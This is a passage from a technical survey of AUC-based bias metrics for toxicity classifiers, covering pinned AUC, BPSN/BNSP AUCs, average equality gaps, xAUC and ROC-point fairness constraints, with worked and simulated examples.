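This thought experiment isolates the effect of the toxic shares, but it combines AUCs from template sentences with shares from real comments, on which the model would have different AUCs. A model with no bias and an AUC of 0.95 for every kind of pair would have a pinned AUC of 0.95. TOXICITY@1 scored harmless "gay" sentences higher than insults about other groups 43% of the time, yet its pinned AUC for "gay" would be 0.946, which would not stand out in a list of pinned AUCs.

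The effect grows with a group's share of toxic comments. The next table uses the toxic shares of five groups in Civil Comments and the same invented bias against each group, with a BPSN AUC of 0.60 and the other three AUCs at 1.

| Comments that mention | Toxic share | BPSN weight | BNSP weight | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a group with the same share as the background | 8.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.900 |
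| women | 13.7% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.929 |
| men | 15.0% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.933 |
| transgender people | 21.3% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.950 |
| heterosexual people | 22.8% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.953 |
| gay or lesbian people | 28.4% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.961 |

The model is equally biased against every group in the table, but the group with the largest share of toxic comments gets the best result. This is a bad property for a measure of this bias, because Dixon and colleagues had traced false positives to words that appear disproportionately often in toxic training comments. If the test comments come from the same source as the training comments, pinned AUC will give false positives the least weight for the words most likely to cause them.

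This dependence on toxic share also undermines a common use of pinned AUC. In their survey, Garg and colleagues recommend it for ranking groups by the amount of bias against them, with the lowest value meaning the most bias. Suppose the BPSN AUC were 0.75 for comments about women and 0.60 for comments about gay people, and all the other AUCs were 1. Pinned AUC would be 0.955 for women and 0.961 for gay people, so the ranking would wrongly show more bias against women. The advice is sound for template sentences, which have equal toxic shares, but not for real comments unless someone has checked the shares first.

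Pinned AUC gives extra weight to false negatives in comments about gay people. If the model scored these comments too low instead of too high, so that the BNSP AUC was 0.60 and the other AUCs were 1, pinned AUC would be 0.82. For a group that is attacked less often than average, false positives would get the extra weight. With a toxic share of 4% in the subgroup and 8% in the background, the BPSN weight is 34% and the bias in the table would lower pinned AUC to 0.86.

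A bias can even raise pinned AUC. In most imperfect models, scoring a group's comments too high lowers the BPSN AUC but raises the BNSP AUC, because toxic comments about the group outscore non-toxic background comments more often. When the group and the background have equal shares of toxic comments, the loss outweighs the gain. But when the BNSP AUC has several times the weight of the BPSN AUC, the gain may outweigh a small loss.

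To put numbers on this, suppose that the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.33 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.95. Now move all of one group's scores upwards:

| Upward shift, in standard deviations | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Pinned AUC, equal shares | Pinned AUC, 8% and 28.4% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
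| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| 1.4 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.910 | 0.950 |
| 2.1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.866 | 0.934 |

With equal shares, pinned AUC falls as the bias grows, as it should. With the shares from Civil Comments, it first rises, then returns to its no-bias value at a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. At that shift, harmless comments about the group outrank toxic background comments about a quarter of the time. The bell curves are a simplification, and a model with different score distributions would reach this point at a different shift. However, the last row is close to the figures for "gay" in TOXICITY@1.

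### What equal shares do not fix

Balancing the shares makes the weights equal, but pinned AUC is still an average, so high values in the other components partly offset a low value in one. A BPSN AUC of 0.5 means that a harmless comment about the group is as likely to rank above a toxic comment about something else as below it. If the other three AUCs are 1, pinned AUC with equal shares is still 0.875, which many people would regard as decent performance.

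In the extreme case, where every harmless comment about a group scored higher than every toxic comment in the background, the BPSN AUC would be 0. Pinned AUC would still be 0.75 if the group and the background had the same share of toxic comments, and about 0.90 with the shares for comments about gay and lesbian people in Civil Comments.

Sudjianto and Liu give a small example of the same dilution in an ordinary AUC. Their six invented cases fall into two groups, and the overall AUC is 0.889. The AUC within the second group is only 0.5, because its one positive case scores 0.6 and its two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.3. Those two positive-negative pairs are only 2/9 of the total, and the model ranks all the others correctly. Pinned AUC dilutes a very small group's results less than ordinary AUC does, because half of the pinned set always comes from the subgroup. In an unpinned test set,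 a group with 1% of the comments would hardly affect the AUC.

Averaging also mixes up different kinds of bias. A pinned AUC of 0.875 with equal shares could mean any of the following, if the remaining AUCs are 1:

- a BPSN AUC of 0.5, so that harmless comments about the group score too high
- a BNSP AUC of 0.5, so that toxic comments about the group score too low
- a subgroup AUC of 0.5, so that the model cannot recognise toxicity in comments about the group
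- a background AUC of 0.5, so that the model fails on everyone else's comments and handles this group's perfectly

These call for different responses. Harmless training text might help with the first, as it did in the team's experiment, but it is not an obvious remedy for the second. The fourth isn't a problem with the group's comments. If all groups use the same background and have equal shares of toxic comments, the background AUC adds the same amount to each group's result, so it doesn't affect comparisons between groups. When the shares differ, the weight of the background AUC varies by group, which can create differences between their results even though the background AUC itself is the same.

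When a test set has only two groups and each serves as the other's background, both groups get the same pinned AUC, whatever share of each group's comments is toxic. Both scores are computed on the same pinned set, which is half first group and half second group.

An example from criminal justice shows how much pinned AUC can hide. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on records of 6,167 defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, and compared people who did not reoffend within two years with people who committed a violent offence. The model ranked the non-reoffender as safer in 73.7% of pairs of Black defendants and 70.1% of pairs of white defendants. In pairs from different groups, it ranked Black non-reoffenders as safer than white violent reoffenders only 60.4% of the time, but white non-reoffenders as safer than Black violent reoffenders 81.3% of the time. If both groups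 reoffended at the same rate, pinned AUC for each would be the average of these four figures, 0.714. That is close to the two within-group AUCs and does not reveal the 21-point gap between the cross-group ones.

### Resampling and reweighting

The obvious fix is to give the subgroup and the background the same toxic share before calculating pinned AUC, for example by discarding comments. In Civil Comments, 10,997 comments mention gay or lesbian people, and about 3,120 of them are toxic. Deleting enough toxic comments to lower that share to 8% would leave only about 685 toxic ones, and the AUCs that depend on them would become noisier.

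It is better to keep every comment about the group and delete harmless background comments at random until 28.4% of the background is toxic. This works because the weights are equal whenever the group and the background have the same toxic share. The background has well over a million harmless comments, so the loss hardly matters. A group with a different toxic share would need a different background, but random deletion leaves the background's AUC the same on average, so the groups' results stay comparable.

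Reweighting the comments avoids deleting any. Each toxic comment in the subgroup gets a weight of p/q, each non-toxic one gets a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q), and each pair is weighted by the product of its two comments' weights. With p = 8% and q = 28.4%, a toxic comment about gay people has a weight of 0.28 and a non-toxic one has a weight of 1.28. The weighted toxic share of the subgroup is then 8%, and all four components of pinned AUC again have a weight of 1/4. In the example with TOXICITY@1, this lowers pinned AUC from 0.946 back to 0.875.

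Balancing a whole test set at once is harder because a comment can mention several identities, so deleting it to correct one group's share of toxic comments also changes the shares of other groups. Reweighting each pinned set separately avoids this problem but cannot make up for too little data. If a group has only thirty toxic comments, its subgroup and BNSP AUCs will be noisy however those comments are weighted.

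Groups with equal shares of toxic comments can also differ in how hard those comments are to detect. The insults aimed at one group may be mostly crude, while those aimed at another are mostly veiled. The second group will then have a lower subgroup AUC even after reweighting. This difference cannot arise in template sentences, because every group receives the same insults.

Reweighting fixes the distortion from unequal toxic shares but not the dilution or the mixing of different biases, because a reweighted pinned AUC is the plain average of the background, subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs. An auditor with the data to calculate that average can also calculate the four AUCs separately. For TOXICITY@1, the individual AUC of 0.57 is far more informative than the average of 0.875.

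Single-number measures remain attractive. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a "group-level AUC" for medical risk scores. It is the fraction of correctly ordered pairs among those that include at least one patient from the group. They argue that separate cross-group AUCs become unwieldy with many groups, since k groups produce k² values. Their measure gives one value per group and can reveal differences that within-group AUCs miss. For a model that predicts cardiovascular disease, the within-group AUCs were 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients, but the group-level AUCs were 0.710 and 0.785.

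The new measure leaves out pairs in which neither patient belongs to the group, so performance on everyone else cannot affect it directly. But it still weights each kind of pair by how many there are. The ratio between its two cross-group weights is the same ratio of odds as in pinned AUC, with disease in place of toxicity. Two groups with identical within-group and cross-group AUCs can therefore have different group-level AUCs if the disease is more common in one of them. Wang and colleagues leave the question of how data imbalance affects the measure to future work.

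## Simulated scores: what the replacement metrics detect and miss

An auditor who has the separate AUCs behind pinned AUC has little reason to average them. In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC separately. They left out the background AUC and added two "average equality gaps", which compare comments with the same label. They simulated seven ways a group's scores can differ from everyone else's and calculated all five metrics for each.

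### Five metrics for each group

The replacement metrics use four sets of comments: toxic and harmless comments that mention the group, and toxic and harmless comments from the background. The background contains only comments that do not mention the group, whereas in pinned AUC it could also include comments that do.

| Metric | Pairs compared | Ideal value | What other values mean |
|---|---|---|---|
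| Subgroup AUC | toxic and harmless comments about the group | 1 | low: the model confuses insults with harmless remarks about the group |
| BPSN AUC | toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | 1 | low: false positives are likely for the group |
| BNSP AUC | harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | 1 | low: false negatives are likely for the group |
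| Positive AEG | toxic comments about the group and toxic background comments | 0 | above 0: the group's toxic comments score higher than other toxic comments; below 0: they score lower and are easier to miss |
| Negative AEG | harmless comments about the group and harmless background comments | 0 | above 0: the group's harmless comments score higher and are more exposed to removal; below 0: they score lower |

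A low BPSN AUC is a problem for a site with a single removal threshold, because a threshold low enough to catch most toxic comments will also remove harmless comments about the group. If the subgroup AUC is high, a separate, higher threshold for that group would in principle solve the problem. No threshold can fix a low subgroup AUC, because the model ranks some harmless comments about the group above toxic ones.

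A model can be unbiased without reaching the ideal value of 1. If it is equally mediocre for every group, it might score 0.85 on all three AUCs. Comparing the AUCs with each other is therefore more informative than judging one alone. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) treats a BPSN AUC below the BNSP AUC as a sign of false positives. The omitted background AUC would also help, since it measures how well the model ranks comments outside the subgroup.

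None of the five metrics depends on the share of toxic comments in the group or in the background, because each compares only two of the four sets. Pinned AUC combines several such comparisons, with weights that change with those shares.

### Defining the average equality gap

An ordinary equality gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates at one threshold. Borkan and colleagues extend it to all thresholds. The simpler of their definitions uses random pairs. For the positive gap, pick one toxic comment from the background and one about the group. Then

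Positive AEG = 1/2 − P(the background comment scores higher)

with ties counting half. The negative gap uses harmless comments instead. If neither set tends to score higher, the probability is 1/2 and the gap is 0. If every comment about the group outscores every background comment, the probability is 0 and the gap reaches its maximum of 0.5. As with AUC, the probability equals the Mann-Whitney count U divided by the number of pairs.

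Of the eight harmless comments that illustrated the threshold problem, the four that mentioned an identity scored 0.30, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and the four background comments scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.85. Which set had the higher false positive rate depended on the threshold. Pairing each identity comment with each background comment gives 16 pairs, and the background comment scores higher in 5 of them. The one at 0.85 outscores all four identity comments, and the one at 0.40 outscores the identity comment at 0.30. The negative AEG is 1/2 − 5/16 = 0.19, so on balance the model scores the identity comments higher.

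The other definition is geometric. For each threshold, plot the group's true positive rate on the horizontal axis and the background's on the vertical axis. If the two rates are always equal, the points lie on the diagonal. The gap is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, which the paper writes as

Positive AEG = ∫₀¹ (y(t) − x(t)) dx(t)

where x(t) is the group's rate at threshold t and y(t) is the background's.

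The sign of this area depends on the direction of integration. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, x falls from 1 to 0, and the integral correctly equals 1/2 minus the pair probability. Integrating from x = 0 to x = 1, as for an ordinary area, gives the opposite sign. One sentence in the paper has the sign wrong, associating −0.5 with a higher true positive rate for the subgroup. The paper's pair definition and all its simulated results follow the other convention, in which a positive gap means that the model scores the subgroup's comments higher. Software can also reverse the sign, because some programs count the pairs in which the first set scores higher and others count the pairs in which it scores lower. A test on a few comments with a known shift will show which pairs a program counts.

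### The seven cases

| Case | Subgroup scores compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | as in B, with more toxic comments about the group | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
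| E | toxic comments lower, harmless comments higher | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F | more spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Cases B and C confirm that the suite fixes the flaw in pinned AUC. All five values are the same in both cases, whereas pinned AUC would be higher for C. Case D nearly mirrors B, with false negatives in place of false positives, and the suite clearly distinguishes the two.

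In case A, only the gaps show the shift clearly. A gap of 0.42 means that a background comment outscores a comment about the group with the same label in 8% of pairs. The shift is large compared with the spread of scores within each label, but small compared with the distance between toxic and harmless scores, so one threshold can still separate the two labels almost perfectly.

A gap therefore doesn't measure a shift in score points. Suppose that the scores of harmless background comments and harmless comments about a group follow bell curves with means of 0.10 and 0.11, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. The negative AEG is again 0.42. Hardly any site would treat the two sets differently unless it published or reviewed comments strictly in order of score. Borkan and colleagues accept that a pattern like case A may not be a problem in every use of a model.

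The gaps also cannot exceed 0.5, which they already reach in case B, so a larger shift would lower the BPSN AUC but leave the gaps unchanged. The template sentences show how this affects a comparison of TOXICITY@1 with the later, mitigated TOXICITY@6.

| Identity term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@1 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
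| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

For "gay", the BPSN AUC improved greatly while the gap barely moved. Both results can be right because the newer model ranked far fewer harmless sentences containing "gay" above insults, but still scored such sentences higher than nearly all other harmless sentences. For "bisexual", the BPSN AUC improved slightly while the gap got worse. The BPSN AUC matters more to a site that removes comments above a threshold, while the gap matters more to a site whose moderators review comments from the highest score down, because it indicates which harmless comments they will see first.

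Cases E and G have almost the same subgroup AUC, 0.93 and 0.92, but their gaps differ sharply. In E, the group's toxic comments score lower than other toxic comments and its harmless comments score higher than other harmless ones, so the two sets of scores are closer together. In G, the scores are scattered in both directions around the same centres. Averaging the positive and negative gaps would hide this difference, because E's values of −0.48 and 0.48 cancel out.

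Simulation is a good way to test how a metric responds, because researchers know exactly which difference they put into the scores and don't depend on human labels. It cannot show how common each pattern is in real classifiers, which might produce case B constantly and case F almost never, or the reverse. Most of the cases contain a single kind of difference, while a real model may both score a group's comments too high and be bad at recognising insults against that group. Borkan and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and leave a more systematic set of simulated distributions to future work.

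### What a gap of zero means

In case F, the group's scores are more spread out than the background's, and no metric changes by more than 0.02. This difference in spread can matter to a site. Suppose, for example, that toxic comments score 0.75 on average and harmless ones 0.25 in both the background and the group. The scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the background and 0.10 in the group. All three AUCs are then above 0.999, and both gaps are 0.

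| Threshold | Harmless comments above it: group | Harmless comments above it: background | Toxic comments below it: group | Toxic comments below it: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.65 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16% | 2% |

A cautious site with a threshold of 0.35 would remove harmless comments about the group seven times as often as other harmless comments. A permissive site with a threshold of 0.65 would miss insults against the group seven times as often as other insults. A site with a threshold of 0.50 would see little of either problem. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the metrics in their suite detects case F, and they recommend more sensitive metrics to anyone who considers it harmful.

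However, they wrongly state that a gap of 0 means the two distributions have identical means. It means only that neither set tends to outscore the other. Oku (2026) gives a counterexample in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, while explaining a statistical test of this same pair probability. One distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The other takes 70% of its values from a bell curve centred on −1 and 30% from one centred on 2.9, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0 and 0.17, yet half the time, a random value from the first distribution is higher than a random value from the second.

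Suppose that these are a model's raw scores for harmless comments, before it converts them to the range from 0 to 1, and that the mixed distribution belongs to one group. The negative AEG is 0 because most of the group's comments get slightly lower scores than usual, which offsets the much higher scores of the rest. The conversion doesn't change the AEG because it preserves the order of the scores. However, a threshold at a raw score of 3 would flag 14% of the group's harmless comments and 7% of other harmless comments.

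Equal means do not guarantee a gap of 0 either. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, compared pairs of skewed distributions with equal means. When two gamma distributions had a skewness of 3 and standard deviations only 10% apart, a value from one was higher than a value from the other 56% of the time. If these were toxicity scores, the gap would be 0.06 or −0.06, larger in size than the gaps in cases F and G. In samples of 1,000 values from each distribution, the Mann-Whitney test found a significant difference 99% of the time. An auditor with a large test set can therefore find a statistically significant gap even when the model's average score is the same for both groups.

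Borkan and colleagues also prove that, for smooth distributions, if the gap is 0, the two true positive rates are equal at one or more thresholds between 0 and 1. But these may be thresholds that nobody wants to use. In the example with the wider spread, the false positive rates are equal at a threshold of 0.25, where the site would remove half of all harmless comments.

Groups' scores can differ even when every group's gap is 0. Oku gives three sets of numbers that can be divided by ten to serve as scores. The first group then has scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the second has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the third has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The second group outscores the first in five of nine pairs, as does the third against the second and the first against the third. If each group's background is the other two groups, all three gaps are exactly 0.

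The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect differences that the gaps miss. According to *How do my distributions differ?*, it tests whether two cumulative distributions are the same, whereas the Mann-Whitney test checks whether either population is more likely to have the higher value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative curves. For harmless comments, this is the largest difference in false positive rates at any threshold. In the example with the wider spread, it is 0.16, at thresholds of about 0.18 and 0.32.

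However, this statistic does not show which group has the higher scores. *Analysis of the structural variability of topologically associated domains*, a study of how DNA folds, prefers the Mann-Whitney test for that reason. An auditor of a toxicity model could report both or plot the scores. Google's tutorial adds histograms of each group's toxic and harmless comments, which would make a pattern like case F easy to spot.

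### When the background contains other groups

The suite is robust to changes in the toxic share, but its results still depend on which other groups are in the test data. Every template sentence contains one of fifty identity terms, so the background for "male" consists of sentences about the other 49. If the model scores sentences with some of those terms too high, the results for "male" get worse.

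In the published figures, TOXICITY@1 ranked harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian" above toxic background sentences in 57%, 43% and 33% of pairs, respectively. These three terms supply 3/49 of the harmless background for any other term. For a typical term, these errors alone lower the BNSP AUC by roughly (0.57 + 0.43 + 0.33) ÷ 49 = 0.027, to about 0.97. Borkan and colleagues report the same value for "male", "female", "white", "european" and several others. The model probably overrated harmless sentences about gay people, which lowered the scores for other terms too. The 0.97 values are therefore not evidence that it underrated insults against men or Europeans.

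The effect is small here because only three of the fifty terms had severely inflated scores. It would be larger in a test set with five groups. One way to avoid it is to use only comments that mention no identity as the background. Surana (2026) did this with a sample from Civil Comments in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. Of the 20,000 test comments, 18,217 mentioned no identity.

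With real comments, missing identity labels can also put some of a group's own comments in the background. Raters labelled only about a quarter of Civil Comments for identity, and Google's tutorial code treats a comment with no label for an identity as not mentioning it. Some comments about gay people may therefore count as background for that group, which would make the difference between the group and the background look smaller than it is.

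### Rankings without score levels

All five metrics use only the order of the scores, so they can improve while a model becomes worse at the thresholds that sites use. Surana found an example in a classifier retrained to give more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. For comments about gay or lesbian people, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.92, and the average score of harmless comments fell from 0.17 to 0.08. But the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.9 rose from zero to 6.4%, and 4.3% scored above 0.99.

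This is possible because the BPSN AUC averages over all pairs. If 4% of the harmless comments outrank every toxic background comment, the BPSN AUC loses only 0.04, and better scores for the other 96% can easily make up for that. But a site that automatically removed comments above 0.9 would start removing harmless comments about gay people that it had previously published. The 4.3% is only about four comments, but a similar tail of high scores appeared among harmless comments about white people and Muslims. It also appeared with another training method, which gave more weight to whichever group the model was currently handling worst.

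Rankings also cannot capture calibration. Before retraining, Surana's model had an average calibration error of 0.010 on the background and 0.096 on comments about gay or lesbian people. Some of this difference is probably noise, because sorting the scores of only 129 comments about the group into 15 bins produces sizeable errors by chance alone. The three largest identity groups, with 474 to 566 comments each, still had errors of about 0.04, four times the background's error. A perfect BPSN AUC would not have ruled this out.

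### The cost of many numbers

The original pinned AUC experiment gave one value per term and combined them into a single figure. The new suite gives five values per group and no total. For the template sentences, Borkan and colleagues printed results for only the 20 worst-performing of 50 terms, which still came to 200 values across two models. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) applied all five metrics to 120 words, producing 600 values per model. If an auditor tested 600 values for significance at the usual 5% level, about 30 would look significant by chance even in an unbiased model.

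Small groups make this worse. Google's tutorial skips every identity with fewer than 100 comments to limit the noise. Surana left the BNSP AUC blank for groups with fewer than 50 toxic comments, which removed four of the eight groups: black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people. People often attack these groups, so false negatives are a serious concern, but the test data contained too few toxic comments about them to measure the false negatives. The BPSN AUC was still available because the only comments it needs about the group are non-toxic ones.

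There is also no rule for choosing between models when the metrics disagree. Surana's retraining raised the BPSN AUC for comments about white people from 0.78 to 0.88 but lowered the BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.83. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the site weighs removing a harmless comment against publishing an insult. Borkan and colleagues consider differences in the AUCs a likely sign of harmful bias and differences in the gaps a possible one, but they leave subtle cases to the judgement of whoever uses the model.

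That may be right for a researcher diagnosing one classifier, but it is inconvenient for a developer comparing dozens of versions. Some users of the suite have therefore shortened it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which tests language models stored at lower numerical precision, omits the gaps and averages each of the three AUCs across identities. This gives three numbers per model, which are easy to compare but don't identify the groups that a model treats badly.

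## Mathematical limits of fairness measures based on AUC

All five replacement metrics missed a difference in spread that would matter to a site with a very low or very high threshold. A sixth metric might catch it, but no set of AUCs can guarantee that a site's decisions treat two groups alike, because an AUC averages over all thresholds and a site uses only one to remove comments. Two groups can have the same average but very different error rates at the site's threshold. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from research on credit, medical and criminal-justice scores, but it also applies to toxicity scores if toxic comments are the positive cases.

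### Comparing across groups with xAUC

The cross-group AUC, or xAUC, which Kallus and Zhou defined in 2019, is the probability that a positive case from one group outscores a negative case from another:

xAUC(a, b) = Pr(a positive case from a scores higher than a negative case from b)

The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a, b) − xAUC(b, a). If a is the subgroup and b is its background, this is the BNSP AUC minus the BPSN AUC. Kallus and Zhou also define "balanced" versions, which compare one group's positive cases with everyone's negative cases, or one group's negative cases with everyone's positive cases. These match the BNSP and BPSN AUCs when the background includes the subgroup.

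One of their audits used records of 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study. They trained a model to predict who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years.

| Person who developed the disease | Person who did not | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| man | man | 76.8% |
| woman | woman | 76.8% |
| man | woman | 79.5% |
| woman | man | 73.7% |

The AUC is the same among women as among men, so comparing subgroup AUCs would show no disparity. But women who developed the disease ranked below healthy men in 26.3% of pairs, while men who developed it ranked below healthy women in 20.5%. Based on the published standard errors, this gap is about 2.4 times its standard error. It would matter to a clinic that offered preventive care to the patients with the highest scores.

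The gap doesn't prove that the model is unfair. If men have the disease more often, a score that correctly reflects their higher risk will also tend to rank healthy men higher. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling such a gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of misranking, even if that outcome is more common in one group than another.

Public agencies have nevertheless relied on within-group AUCs as evidence of fairness. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) describes PATTERN, a tool that the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether federal prisoners will reoffend. In a 2020 report, the department called the tool racially neutral because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The department later changed the thresholds between risk categories, partly to reduce racial and ethnic disparities that the nearly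 equal AUCs had not prevented.

A developer can close an xAUC gap with little loss of overall AUC. Kallus and Zhou did so for the COMPAS data by transforming one group's scores without changing their order, which left the within-group AUCs the same. The gap between the cross-group AUCs shrank from 21 percentage points to less than one, while the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But a model that satisfies these AUC equalities can still make very uneven decisions.

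### Five equalities that cover the rest

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, studied AUC-based fairness requirements for two groups as a single family. Each one says that two AUCs should be equal, and each AUC compares some mixture of the groups' positive and negative cases with another. The whole family can be built from five elementary equalities. For toxicity scores and two groups A and B, they are:

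1. Non-toxic comments about A outscore non-toxic comments about B half the time (a negative AEG of 0).
2. Toxic comments about A outscore toxic comments about B half the time (a positive AEG of 0).
3. Toxic comments about A and toxic comments about B are equally likely to outscore non-toxic comments about A.
4. Toxic comments about A outscore non-toxic comments about B as often as toxic comments about B outscore non-toxic comments about A (an xAUC disparity of 0).
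5. Toxic comments about A and toxic comments about B are equally likely to outscore non-toxic comments about B.

For example, adding the third, fourth and fifth equalities gives the condition for equal subgroup AUCs. If both groups share the same background, a weighted sum of the third and fifth gives the condition for equal BNSP AUCs. The condition for equal pinned AUCs also belongs to this family, with weights that depend on the shares of toxic comments.

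Some equalities between AUCs are not sensible requirements. One example is the requirement that toxic comments about A outscore non-toxic comments about A as often as they outscore toxic comments about B. A useful model that treated both groups identically would fail it, because the first probability would be well above one half and the second would be exactly one half.

Theorem 1 in the paper identifies which AUC equalities are sensible requirements. An equality is sensible if it is certain to hold whenever comments about the two groups are statistically indistinguishable once the label is known, so that every possible model gives both groups the same score distribution for each label. The theorem proves that the sensible equalities are exactly the weighted combinations of the five. A model that satisfies all five therefore satisfies every sensible equality.

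Vogel and colleagues illustrate the weakness of such tests with a bank that lends to anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The positive cases are people who would repay, and a higher score is better. The scores of people who would not repay have the same distribution in both groups. Creditworthy people in either group are equally likely to outscore them, which satisfies the equality behind the BNSP AUC. But creditworthy people in the first group mostly score above 0.8, with a few very low scores, while those in the second are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 60% in the second.

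Both rejection rates are 20% at a threshold of 0.72. At that threshold, however, the bank would also lend to about 25% of the people who would not repay, which it may not be able to afford. Vogel and colleagues prove that two continuous ROC curves with equal areas must cross, but their proof does not determine where. The guarantee is weaker for subgroup AUCs, because the crossing may correspond to a different threshold in each group.

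### A model that passes every AUC test

The bank's model satisfies one equality, and a direct comparison of creditworthy people in the two groups might still have exposed the problem. A smaller invented example satisfies all five equalities. The scores of non-toxic comments are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Toxic comments about group A all score 0.7. Half of the toxic comments about group B score 0.4, perhaps because the insults are veiled, and the other half score 1.0.

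With evenly spread non-toxic scores, a toxic comment at 0.7 scores higher than 70% of the non-toxic comments. The AUC therefore equals the average toxic score, which is 0.7 for group A and (0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.7 for group B. Because the non-toxic distributions are identical for the two groups, both subgroup AUCs and both cross-group AUCs are 0.7, and the negative AEG is 0. The positive AEG is also 0, because a toxic comment about A scores higher than half of the toxic comments about B.

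| Threshold | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A site with a threshold of 0.8 would leave up every insult against group A and remove half of those against group B. At a threshold of 0.6, it would remove a larger share of the insults against group A than of those against group B. The two groups' true positive rates are equal only at thresholds below 0.4, where the site would remove more than 60% of harmless comments.

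Pinned AUC would also be 0.7, regardless of the share of toxic comments in each group, since it is a weighted average of AUCs that are all 0.7. The result would be the same if the scores weren't identical but clustered loosely, with toxic scores around 0.45 and 0.95 for group B and around 0.7 for group A. Real models will rarely balance so exactly, but nearly equal AUCs don't rule out such differences either. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would detect the difference, since it is 0.5 for the toxic comments in the original example.

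### Constraints at chosen points of the ROC curve

One response is to require equalised odds for the score itself, so that the groups have identical score distributions for each label. Vogel and colleagues reject this as too restrictive because it would often ruin the model's ability to rank. They propose enforcing equality only at points that matter for the intended use.

For non-toxic comments, this means finding the threshold that flags a chosen fraction α of those about group A, such as one eighth, and checking what fraction of those about group B it flags:

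Δ(α) = fraction of group B flagged − α

The same check applies to toxic comments, and every Δ should be close to 0. Training maximises the model's overall AUC minus a penalty for each Δ. The team proves that small differences at several points also limit the differences at the points in between, and that closer points give a tighter limit. The proof requires score distributions without flat or steep parts, so it would not cover a model that gave every toxic comment about one group the same score.

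They tested the method on four standard datasets, with penalties at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4 for both labels. They compared it with training for overall AUC alone and with training under one AUC equality chosen to suit the task. The "largest gap" below is the largest of the four differences on the test data.

| Dataset | AUC, no constraint | AUC, one AUC equality | AUC, ROC points | Largest gap, no constraint | Largest gap, one AUC equality | Largest gap, ROC points |
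|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending, by race) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| German (credit, by sex) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Bank (marketing, by age) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

On the Adult dataset, without constraints, a threshold that wrongly classed 25% of low-earning women as high earners did the same to 61% of low-earning men. With the ROC constraints, the two percentages were within about one point of each other. However, the constraints also lowered AUC from 0.91 to 0.87, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 9% to 13%.

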